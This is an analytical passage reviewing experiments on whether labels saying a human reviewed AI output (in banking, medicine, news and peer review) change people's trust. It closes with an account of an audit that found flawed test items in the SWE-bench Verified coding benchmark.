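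Suppose that a banker's involvement raises the share of decisions that follow the advice by r, spread evenly over right and wrong advice, and that a share a of the advice is right. People then make ra more right decisions and r(1 − a) more wrong ones, so the share of right decisions changes by

r(2a − 1).

If reliance rises by the online estimate of 7.1 points and the advice is right 70% of the time, people make the right decision 2.8 percentage points more often. If the advice were right only 40% of the time, the same extra reliance would make them right 1.4 points less often. People trust the advice more regardless of whether it is right, so the benefit depends on the quality of the advice, which a banker's involvement did not measurably improve in this case.

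In the bank, customers with a banker involved had payoffs about 45% higher, according to the regression. The gain came from the riskier loans. Both usable risky loans defaulted, so customers who heeded the warning kept money they would otherwise have lost. Yang and colleagues caution that the same trust could leave customers worse off where the AI is unreliable.

People's attitudes to AI advice may also have changed since the customers made these decisions in 2021. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund were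 significantly less effective.

The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as coming from a bank with a disclosed interest. If AI is already this persuasive, adding a banker may increase reliance much less than it did in 2021. But an exchange with a chatbot gives people more to respond to than a one-line recommendation. The experiment also compared AI advisers with human ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if a banker approved the chatbot's advice.

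### Medical advice from AI and a clinician

Larger experiments in medicine show a similar increase in trust, but they measure what people say they would do. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) showed 879 members of a Dutch hospital's patient panel four simulated results from an app that assesses moles. One high-risk and one low-risk result came from AI alone, and another of each came from AI together with a teledermatologist, a skin specialist who assesses photos remotely.

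Average trust in the result, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.7 for AI alone and 76.9 with the dermatologist. Participants also had 1.7 times the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice when a dermatologist was involved, which would raise a 50% chance to about 63%.

Every participant saw both kinds of advice, so they could easily work out that the researchers were interested in the dermatologist. People who see only one version might react less. The participants, who were 62 on average, were volunteers on a hospital's panel and may view doctors more favourably than most people do.

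Swain and colleagues also defined the highest level of adherence differently for each result. After a high-risk result, it was a same-day appointment with a family doctor, and after a low-risk result, it was monitoring the mole or doing nothing. More adherence to correct low-risk results would spare doctors many unnecessary appointments. Swain and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study in which people with low-risk app results had twice as many insurance claims for harmless skin lesions, apparently because the app had not reassured them. But if the app misses a melanoma, the people who follow its advice most closely don't see a doctor. The moles were imaginary, so the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

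*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a review label. The researchers asked 340 US patients about a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They varied eight pieces of information on the app's label, including whether it said that the patient's own healthcare provider had verified the AI's results.

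When patients chose between pairs of labels, four pieces of information each made them 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device. Two of these were the statement about provider verification and a high accuracy figure instead of a low one. The statement therefore influenced patients about as much as evidence that the device worked well. This may be reasonable if the provider would catch most of the device's errors, but patients weren't told what share the provider would catch.

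In a second experiment, patients rated the labels one at a time. The verification statement raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the device (odds ratio 1.47) and lowered the odds of a stronger wish for a second opinion (odds ratio 0.75). The lower odds of wanting a second opinion are a small sign that a review label may reduce scrutiny. Some reduction makes sense, since a patient whose provider has already checked the result has less need of another opinion. But these patients read the label before the watch had produced any results, so they were responding to a promise that a provider would verify them.

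The medical experiments don't test the most important case, where an expert appears to have approved a wrong answer. Readers can't be relied on to notice the error. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source were willing to act on low-accuracy AI answers, much as they would on a doctor's.

### When human supervision made AI less credible

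The clearest contrary result comes from investment research. Nagpal and Cotte (2026), in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?*, gave people the same AI-generated report but attributed it to a human, an AI with hidden reasoning, an AI with reasoning open to inspection, or an AI under human supervision. People rated the supervised AI least credible, but the differences were small, and the stated source had no effect on how people invested.

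This finding is hard to reconcile with the bank experiment if any mention of a human makes AI advice more persuasive. One difference is how much information readers had for judging the advice. The bank's customers saw seven facts about a loan, an estimate of the risk and a recommendation, but could not see how the adviser had reached it. Readers of a full research report can judge the argument itself, so they have less need to rely on the label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) supports this explanation. Its participants rated experts' advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, and could tell the two apart by the writing even without labels.

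The label's wording may matter too. A customer who reads that their own bank manager decides on every recommendation knows who is responsible. "Human-supervised AI" is vaguer. It may suggest that the AI is not good enough to be left alone, and it doesn't tell the customer whether anyone read this particular report. Nagpal and Cotte's second experiment somewhat supports this interpretation. They compared five beliefs that might explain why a source seems credible, and the best explanation was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it."

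If that belief is what matters, a label such as "reviewed by a physician" might succeed where "human-supervised" failed, because readers wouldn't have to guess whether a competent person had checked the report. But the finding is a statistical association between belief and credibility. Some readers may have found the report convincing first and then assumed that a competent person had checked it.

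### Comfort or a belief that somebody checked

Yang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a human presence makes people more comfortable following advice. They rely on the elaboration likelihood model, a 1980s theory of persuasion. According to this theory, people can be persuaded by weighing the content of a message or by cues around it, such as the emotional appeal of its source, and the cues tend to matter more when a decision is difficult or uncertain.

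The researchers first looked for signs that customers expected better advice. If customers had thought that a banker and an AI complemented each other, they should have followed the pair more than the banker alone. Instead, they followed the advice an estimated 5.4 points less when the researchers mentioned the AI, though this difference could be chance. In the online experiment, participants guessed how accurate each adviser would be before learning which one they had. They expected the AI to be right about 70% of the time and a banker to be right less often, and these expectations did not explain why they followed the banker's advice more.

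This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people simply think bankers are better at predicting defaults. The evidence that emotion is the cause is weaker. People who were unsure about their own first decisions reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. But accounting for emotional trust reduced the estimated effect of the banker only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, leaving more than four-fifths of it unexplained.

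Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so some may have reported feelings that matched what they had already done. The test was less fair to the rival explanation, cognitive trust, which covers judgements such as whether the adviser is competent. Answers to the three questions about cognitive trust agreed poorly with one another, and a measure that noisy can easily miss a real effect. The banker's estimated effect on cognitive trust was slightly larger than on emotional trust, though neither was statistically significant on average.

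The two explanations overlap. A belief that somebody competent has checked the output is a belief about quality, but people can form it at a glance, without examining the output, and it may also be what makes them feel comfortable. The explanations lead to different predictions about how people would respond to details of the review. If people rely on labelled output because they infer that the check was adequate, their trust should fall when they learn that it took 15 seconds. If human involvement is comforting in itself, that detail should matter much less, and a worthless review could be almost as persuasive as a careful one.

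### Whether the extra trust is unwarranted

In-Mind argues that human review can make people trust AI more without improving its output. Its example compares two hospitals that use an AI called DocBot. AutoMedica follows DocBot's treatment plans as they are, while BetterTogether has doctors who review the plans and can change them. Many people would prefer BetterTogether. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that the human catches its mistakes. If BetterTogether's doctors approve every plan, its patients trust DocBot more but get the same treatment they would get at AutoMedica. The article compares a purely symbolic human to the picture of a credit card shown on a phone during a payment, which only makes the process feel familiar.

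The bank experiment partly fits this argument. Customers relied more on the advice when a banker was involved, even though the bankers did not measurably improve it. But customers had been following good advice too rarely, so the extra reliance made them better off. Trust can therefore be unwarranted in the sense that people have a poor reason for it, even if they trust something no more than it deserves. A bank that knows its AI is accurate might defend the banker's presence because it makes customers better off. However, the banker's presence would also make inaccurate advice more persuasive, and customers would have no way to tell which they were getting.

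Human involvement can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors, and In-Mind accepts much of this defense. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a treatment plan or consider unusual circumstances, and can try to persuade the doctor to change it. If something goes wrong, somebody can be held accountable. Participants in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* similarly said that human oversight added reassurance and accountability. A patient who chooses BetterTogether for these reasons is not making a mistake, even if its diagnoses are no more accurate than AutoMedica's.

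The reply works only if the human can do these things. In-Mind gives the example of a doctor who can't explain DocBot's results or has no authority to change them. Patients who expect an explanation or a chance to object would then be trusting the hospital for something it doesn't provide. A review label is a particularly weak basis for such expectations, because a reviewer may have no contact with a text's readers or, like Doximity's reviewers, no liability for the text.

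The reply also supports a narrower kind of trust than the experiments measured. Being able to complain to a bank manager is a good reason to use a bank's service, but it doesn't make a borrower less likely to default. Swain and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the result itself, and accountability alone is no reason to think a mole is harmless. It might be an indirect reason, if reviewers who expect to answer for mistakes check more carefully. In the online loan experiment, people were somewhat more likely to say that the adviser shared responsibility for their decisions when a banker was involved, but in a sample of 87 the difference could easily have been due to chance.

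Being able to contest a decision also helps only people who suspect that something is wrong with it. Zhu and colleagues found that patients were less inclined to seek a second opinion when the AI's result was labeled as verified by their provider. If the provider has missed an error, those patients have someone to complain to but are less likely to discover the error.

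## Whether a review statement offsets distrust of AI labels

The German savings bank's customers followed advice more often when they knew a banker was involved than when they thought it came from AI alone. But a newspaper or hospital that uses AI could instead have a person do the work, or not disclose the AI. Compared with those options, a line such as "written with AI and checked by an editor" starts at a disadvantage, because it tells readers about the AI as well as the check.

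In most experiments, telling readers that a person was involved does not raise their trust in AI output to the level they give purely human work. Results differ on whether it recovers some of the trust lost to the AI label or none. Most of the experiments measure average trust, which can change without readers getting better at telling accurate content from inaccurate content.

### What an AI label does by itself

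In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, which found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

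These experiments measured trust in the person or firm using AI, not belief in a particular text. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to impressions that the person is departing from normal practice, is less committed to the work and is less authentic. Human review addresses only some of these concerns, since an editor who carefully checks an AI draft has put in effort but still hasn't written the article.

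Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use than when the user discloses it, so keeping quiet is not necessarily safer. If disclosure lowers trust by D and exposure lowers it by E, someone who cares only about trust does better by keeping quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below D/E. For example, if disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure by 24, keeping quiet preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A review statement that reduced the loss from disclosure to 8 points would lower that threshold to one-third, so it could make disclosure more attractive without recovering all the lost trust.

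Readers also judge AI-written text more harshly. The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes research in which people believed news less when they knew AI had written it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, who gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written a piece or helped write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

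The main contrary evidence comes from research on political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies that most Americans had no firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 people read one argument. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. People rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

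The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it could have removed at most about a fifth of the arguments' effect. The comparison with the human label is less conclusive, because the AI label reduced the effect by an estimated one point or so, and the data are compatible with a reduction of nearly three.

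The AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' study also described the model as an expert, which may have made it more reassuring than publishers' labels. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the arguments by hand, so a person had checked the AI output, but no label mentioned the check.

These results can fit with Schilke and Reimann's, because a reader can think less of somebody for using AI and still judge their argument on its merits and find it convincing. People's ratings also don't always match their behaviour. Martin Abel, an economist, asked 654 people to assess the start of a short story and say how much money or work they would give up to read the rest. Those who thought AI had written it rated it significantly lower, but they spent just as long reading and were willing to give up just as much to finish it. This held even among the 36% who said they valued human writing over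 AI writing.

Where an AI label doesn't reduce trust in a text, there is no distrust for a review statement to offset. If the statement still makes people rely more on the text, they will rely on it more than they would have with no label.

### Adding a person to the label

According to Ober, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell with each of several gentler disclosures of AI use, including one that said AI had only done the proofreading and one that said a human had reviewed the AI's output.

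The review statement didn't prevent the loss of trust, but it may have reduced it. If a plain disclosure lowers trust by 18 points and a disclosure with a review statement lowers it by 10, the statement offsets 8 points of the loss. To measure that offset, an experimenter has to compare the two disclosures with each other as well as with no disclosure.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) made that comparison in two experiments with 2,280 people. Everyone read the same four short online exchanges, in which somebody asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received an answer. One group thought the answers came from a physician, another from AI, and a third from a physician and AI together. In the second experiment, the third group's source was an AI-supported chatbot whose answers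 a licensed doctor had "revised and supplemented", and participants also read that a doctor reviewed every response on the platform.

The label naming both AI and a physician is close to the wording UC San Diego Health puts on its messages, but mentioning the physician does not seem to have reduced distrust. In the first experiment, people rated advice with this label as 0.29 standard deviations less reliable than advice labeled as coming from a physician alone. For advice labeled as coming from AI alone, the gap was 0.28. Both gaps are modest, so if one person saw the physician-only label and another saw either of the other two, the first would give the higher rating roughly 58% of the time.

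The first experiment had 350 people under each label and could have missed a recovery of up to about half the loss. The second found the same pattern in a representative UK sample with 410 people per label. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved, whether or not a doctor was involved too.

Only the combined label was true. Reis and colleagues had drafted the answers with ChatGPT, and a physician had then edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy. Participants trusted the answers less with this label than when they were falsely told that a doctor had written everything.

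One result from the second experiment points the other way. At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. When the platform combined AI with a doctor, 22.9% saved the link, compared with 19.3% for the doctor alone and 18.5% for AI alone. The gaps between the doctor's platform and the other two could be due to chance, so people at least didn't avoid the AI platforms. But saving a link may only show curiosity, and nobody had to act on medical advice.

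Other studies have mostly found that human involvement doesn't remove the penalty. A blog post by Glessmer (2025) quotes Shekar and colleagues' finding that labelling medical answers as coming from a doctor assisted by AI brought "no significant improvement in evaluations", although people trusted answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for messages written with AI's help as well as for those written wholly by AI.

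Creative writing is the clearest example of human involvement making almost no difference. In one of the 16 experiments, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories written by people, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Believing that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and believing that a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390. Readers seemed to mind because they saw the story as less authentic. A reviewer can confirm a dose or a date but can't make a story more authentic by approving it, so a review statement will probably reduce distrust more for factual text than for fiction.

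The result from Reis and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the skin cancer experiment by Swain and colleagues, where adding a dermatologist raised trust. Much of the difference may arise because Swain's participants could compare results with and without the dermatologist, whereas Reis's participants saw only one label, as patients usually do. Reis and colleagues also asked people to judge advice given to a stranger, which may have made a doctor's involvement feel less important than it would for a mole on their own skin.

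### What readers think the person did

A review statement could fail to offset distrust because readers underestimate the human reviewer's contribution, or because they understand it and still prefer human work. Better wording would help only in the first case.

Altay and Gilardi, cited by Gallegos and colleagues, found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they are true or written by humans, because people assume that AI did everything. If so, a newsroom could recover some trust by telling readers that an editor was involved.

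Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested how well this correction works. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same one of four labels on every comment or no labels. Participants rated how logical each comment was and, at the end, how much they trusted the commenter, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

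| Label | Trust in the commenter | How logical the flawed comments seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Participants thought the two mixed labels described different kinds of work. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that AI had the ideas and a person refined them. The second is much closer to human review.

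Trust was 0.76 points higher for the human label than for the AI label. "AI with human assistance" raised trust above the AI label by about a sixth of that difference, but this increase was not statistically significant. "Human with AI assistance" raised it by about three-fifths. When the two mixed labels were compared directly, participants gave the commenter a better overall evaluation under "human with AI assistance", but the difference in trust was not significant.

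These participants understood that a person had refined the AI's ideas, and still trusted the commenter little more than they trusted an AI. So correcting readers' assumption that AI did all the work may not be enough to offset their distrust. Readers seem to care who had the ideas, and a reviewer comes in after that. But "assistance" is a weak word, because it doesn't imply that the person was an expert or had the power to reject the comment.

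Readers trusted the unlabelled comments least, which complicates any claim that disclosure destroys trust. Gallegos and colleagues found that among people who saw no label, 39% believed a human had written the message, 31% believed AI had, and the rest were unsure. Publishers can no longer count on readers to assume that unlabelled text has a human author. A publisher who says nothing may already be losing some of the trust that an AI label would lose, in which case adding a review statement risks less than it would have a few years ago.

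A lower rating for combined human and AI work needn't reflect lower quality. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with expertise in machine learning three versions of research abstracts. The readers preferred abstracts written by humans and edited by AI over those written by either alone. They couldn't reliably tell which version was which, but their guesses about AI involvement still affected their ratings. The AI did the editing, so the study isn't evidence about human reviewers.

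### When the doctor looks at the AI's answer

Describing the person's work in more detail can affect trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor, who always made the final diagnosis. In some versions the doctor used no AI, in others the AI highlighted features in retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed.

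In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features. It fell to 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to approve.

Some participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would sway the doctor, and said they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis first. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 570 people. When the doctor considered the images and the AI's suggested diagnosis together, trust was 4.87, compared with 5.17 without AI. When the doctor gave an independent assessment before looking at the AI's suggestion, trust was 5.35, not significantly different from the rating without AI.

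This is the strongest evidence that describing a person's work can restore lost trust. But the usual review statement, "A doctor reviewed the AI's diagnosis", describes something like the arrangement that people trusted least. The arrangement that restored trust had the doctor use the AI as a second opinion on their own judgement. To get the same effect honestly, a hospital would have to change the order of the work as well as the label, and a doctor who works out the answer before reading the AI's draft saves little time.

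Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people who had to make their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to rely on that advice when it was wrong. Patients who trust a review more when it follows this order may therefore be responding to a real improvement in the review, unlike customers who respond to the mere presence of a banker.

The effect on whether people said they would follow the doctor's advice was weaker. In the first experiment, the kind of AI support made no significant difference. In the second, the benefit of having the doctor judge first narrowly missed statistical significance. All the imagined visits ended with worrying results that called for action, and people may follow such advice to be safe even if they dislike how the doctor reached it. An all-clear might have been a better test, because people who distrust it have a reason to look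 for another doctor.

The participants were also about 25 years old on average, much younger than most people with glaucoma. The analysis of the second survey left out the 13% of participants who got the order of the doctor's work wrong, but the pattern was the same when everyone who misread the descriptions was included. Patients skimming a one-line label would probably miss that detail more often.

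### Whether readers believe the check took place

A review statement can reassure readers only if they believe it. The German tabloid Express publishes articles made largely with AI under the byline Klara Indernach, whose initials, KI, are the German abbreviation for AI. Simon's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* describes a note below each article that says the editorial team edited and checked the text and names the editor responsible.

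That note is more specific than most labels, but many readers may doubt that journalists routinely check AI output. Simon cites a Reuters Institute survey in six countries in which only a third of people thought that journalists always or often do so. The note might be new information to the others, and so raise their trust more than that of readers who already assumed journalists check. Or they might dismiss it as something publishers say. Naming the editor may make the claim more believable because it gives readers somebody to blame for errors.

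People's stated preferences are also a poor guide to how they will react. Simon notes that most survey respondents are uncomfortable with news made entirely by AI but accept news made mostly by humans with some help from AI, and that almost all want labels on at least some content. Yet a label can lower trust in the article. Both responses may be sincere, because people can want to know whether AI was used and still like the article less once they know.

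A small pilot study offers some evidence that mentioning human supervision increases trust. According to the trade publication MediaCat UK, researchers interviewed 18-to-30-year-olds about video advertisements, and participants placed more trust in those "created with AI assistance and human supervision". A few interviews can't establish the size of this effect, and advertisements rarely contain anything a viewer needs a supervisor to verify. The participants also disliked advertisements that seemed to lack a human presence, so the phrase may have reassured them more about the advertisement's style than its accuracy.

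### Why average trust cannot settle the question

In all these comparisons, lost trust counts as a problem to fix. That is reasonable for the medical advice in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, which a physician had checked, but lower trust is appropriate when the labelled text is wrong.

In an online experiment in spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the reliability of eight posts about food and health, written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. GPT-4 wrote all eight, but only some participants, chosen at random, saw each post with a red notice about its AI origin.

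The notice lowered ratings of the true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised ratings of the false ones, which is the opposite of what an AI disclosure label is supposed to do. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI were no better protected overall. Their ratings of true posts fell more, and the increase for false posts was smaller on only one of the two topics.

The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective but cold, which could make a false claim that sounds factual more believable and a true one that needs explaining less believable. A simpler explanation may be that the notice made participants less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people tended to find credible and false posts that they tended to doubt, so less certainty would move both sets of ratings towards the middle. Either way, the notice made it harder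 for people to tell true posts from false ones.

A label can shrink the difference in trust between true and false posts without changing average trust. Suppose readers rate true posts at 3.8 and false ones at 2.0 without a label, and at 3.6 and 2.2 with one. The gap falls from 1.8 points to 1.4, but the average is 2.9 both times, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the label was harmless.

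The same problem affects any attempt to restore trust with a review statement. If a label lowers average trust by 0.2 points and mentioning an editor restores it, readers may have regained confidence in the true posts, or they may just as easily have become more trusting of the false ones.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants were worst at noticing bad arguments under the labels they trusted most. They rated the sound comments similarly whatever the label. But when they thought a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, they rated the flawed ones almost a point higher than participants who saw no label. They also finished in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28, and were just as confident in their judgements.

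Half of the comments were flawed, so the participants who trusted the commenter least may have judged most accurately. Raising trust in AI-assisted comments to the level of human ones would have made readers judge them as poorly as they judged the human ones. Real comment sections may contain fewer fallacies, in which case the extra trust would do less harm, but readers would also get less practice in spotting fallacies.

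The label "AI with human assistance" largely avoided this harm. Participants rated the flawed comments at 2.59 under that label and 2.53 under the AI label. It did little to make bad arguments more convincing, but it also recovered little trust. A label that named a qualified reviewer might recover more trust and also make bad arguments more convincing, since the reviewer's authority can reassure readers about an incorrect answer as easily as a correct one.

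The paper on the Chinese experiment proposes a different remedy, which the experiment did not test. It would add a second notice to AI-written posts, warning that nobody had independently verified the information. Like the question mark on CataractBot's unchecked answers, this notice would tell readers that a review had not taken place. It would help if it led people to look up the claims and reject the false ones. If it only made them doubt every post a little more, they would lose confidence in good health advice as well as in rumours.

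## What peer review, certificates and "verified" marks show

A notice that nobody has verified a post helps readers only if they have some idea what verification would have added. Science has had this problem for years. Journals usually send a paper to other researchers for peer review before publishing it, but many researchers also post papers online as preprints before any review. The public has had far longer to learn what "peer-reviewed" means than what "human-verified" means.

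### What readers make of "peer-reviewed"

In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) tested whether people outside science treat preprints differently from peer-reviewed articles. They gave 204 people in Germany short descriptions of five findings, including one that poverty drains people's attention. Some participants read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles and others that they came from preprints, though all five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. On a scale from 1 to 7, average credibility was 4.24 for findings presented as peer-reviewed and 4.09 for those presented as preprints. Among 466 Americans, the averages were 4.73 and 4.58.

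Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wingen and colleagues conclude that people find the two equally credible unless somebody explains the terms. That is slightly too strong, because the gap was 0.15 points in both studies, and pooling them brings it close to the usual threshold for significance. The difference would still be tiny if it were real.

Explaining peer review to readers widened the gap. In another study, 113 German students first read a paragraph that described peer review as the gold standard and said that preprints appear without it. They rated the peer-reviewed findings at 4.15 and the preprints at 3.67. The rating for peer-reviewed findings was almost the same as in the first German study, while the rating for preprints was about 0.4 points lower. This comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the two groups separately. The pattern makes sense,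 though, if people assume that somebody has checked any scientific finding they hear about. They then learn nothing new from the words "peer-reviewed" and change their minds only when they learn that a review is missing.

Most people probably don't assume that journalists routinely check AI output, so "checked by an editor" could raise trust more than "peer-reviewed" does.

Wingen and colleagues then tested a notice short enough to print on a preprint. It explained that independent researchers usually evaluate a scientific article and that this one had not yet been evaluated. Among 727 Americans, the credibility rating was 4.65 for peer-reviewed findings, 4.39 for preprints when the notice seemed to come from the authors, and 4.31 when it seemed to come from elsewhere. Another group read only that preprints are not peer reviewed, without an explanation, and gave a rating of 4.42. Compared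 with that statement alone, the explanation lowered credibility by about a tenth of a point at most.

The explanation had a bigger effect on what people believed about the checking than on whether they believed the finding. Agreement that the quality of the findings "has been strictly controlled" fell from 4.27 with the bare statement to about 3.8 with the explanation. People can apparently understand that a check was missing and still believe the finding almost as much as before. If the same is true of AI output, a hospital that reports a 15-second review might give patients a more accurate idea of the review without much changing how far they trust the answer.

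Even these modest effects come from unusually attentive readers. In the last study, the researchers excluded about 30% of the people they recruited for failing questions about what they had just read, despite a second chance. The explanation also worked better on people who said they already knew how scientific publishing works, who presumably needed it least. The gap was much larger, 5.63 against 4.00, when 52 people rated the two kinds of publication side by side, but readers rarely see them that way.

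Later work on news stories is more discouraging. Chelsea Ratcliff, Alice Fleerackers and colleagues tested the effect of telling readers that the research in a story was a preprint. According to an abstract reproduced by Digital Scholarship, this made no difference to how people evaluated the story or to their attitudes to vaccines, though wording that hedged the findings did make a difference. Lab Manager's *People Don’t Know What a Preprint Is. Here’s Why That Matters* reports that 75% of participants gave a definition of "preprint" that showed they didn't really understand the term. Fleerackers told the University of Georgia that the label "doesn't seem to move the needle" even with a brief definition.

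A blog post published by PLOS describes people who mistakenly took "preprint" to mean "complete and credible" work, a finished journal article not yet printed. ASAPbio's *Public Understanding of Preprints*, a group review of another study by Fleerackers and colleagues, notes that only a minority of participants could define the term adequately. It adds that brief definitions in news articles may help less than some guidelines imply.

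These results don't directly contradict those of Wingen and colleagues, whose participants judged bare claims and had to show they knew where the claims came from. Someone reading a news story sees the word only in passing, with the whole story to think about. Patients and newspaper readers see AI review labels in much the same way, so the news experiments are probably the better guide.

The public's confusion over peer review is most relevant to labels that are equally unclear, such as "human in the loop" or a green tick. It is less relevant to "reviewed by a physician", since most people know what a physician is. Even there, the hedging result suggests that saying plainly what remains uncertain may have more effect than naming a procedure.

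### Seals and the organisations that want them

A journal reviews every paper it publishes, but a company usually chooses whether to apply for a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman, examines how this choice affects website privacy seals, using separate data on which sites were safe. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a somewhat stricter rival, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

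Sites with a trust seal can be less trustworthy on average than sites without one, even if no applicant lies. Suppose that 3% of sites are untrustworthy, and that a fifth of them apply for a seal because customers are wary of them, while only a tenth of the trustworthy sites apply. If the issuer approves everyone, about 5.8% of the sites with a seal are untrustworthy, compared with 2.7% of the rest. The issuer would have to reject half of the untrustworthy applicants to make the two rates equal.

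Seals can still increase people's trust in AI. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, by Scharowski and colleagues (2023), found that labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?*, by Wischnewski and colleagues, found no general effect, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. That response is sensible if the institution checks carefully, but a well-known issuer may not, as TRUSTe shows.

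Most review labels on AI output have no outside issuer. The hospital or publisher writes the label and decides when to use it. Whether the worst services would be the most eager to use one depends on what it costs. A careless company may not want to pay doctors to read every answer. But if companies can print the label without doing the review, the services with the weakest output have the most to gain from it. Comparing error rates in AI services with and without review labels, as in Edelman's method, would settle the question.

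### A coding test checked by three engineers

AI companies measure their models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. For two of the most widely cited benchmarks, the organisers had experts review the problems, and auditors later counted some of the errors the experts had missed. The audits show how long a claim of expert review can last among technically skilled readers who have good reason to question it. They don't measure how well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, because the errors were in tests and answer keys, and people had made most of them.

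SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one independently. The 500 problems that passed the review became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Almost no AI answer is reviewed this thoroughly before someone reads it.

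OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail unless the model chose the same name. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

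The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 problems audited, which the auditors had picked as the most likely to be unfair. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. The auditors also knew which problems a strong model had repeatedly failed, which gave them a good reason to check those problems that the original reviewers lacked.

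In the 18 months between the review and the audit, companies routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. OpenAI also used the scores to track potentially dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the last six months of that period. If the 82 flawed problems had really been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%, and this unnoticed ceiling would partly explain the apparent slowdown.

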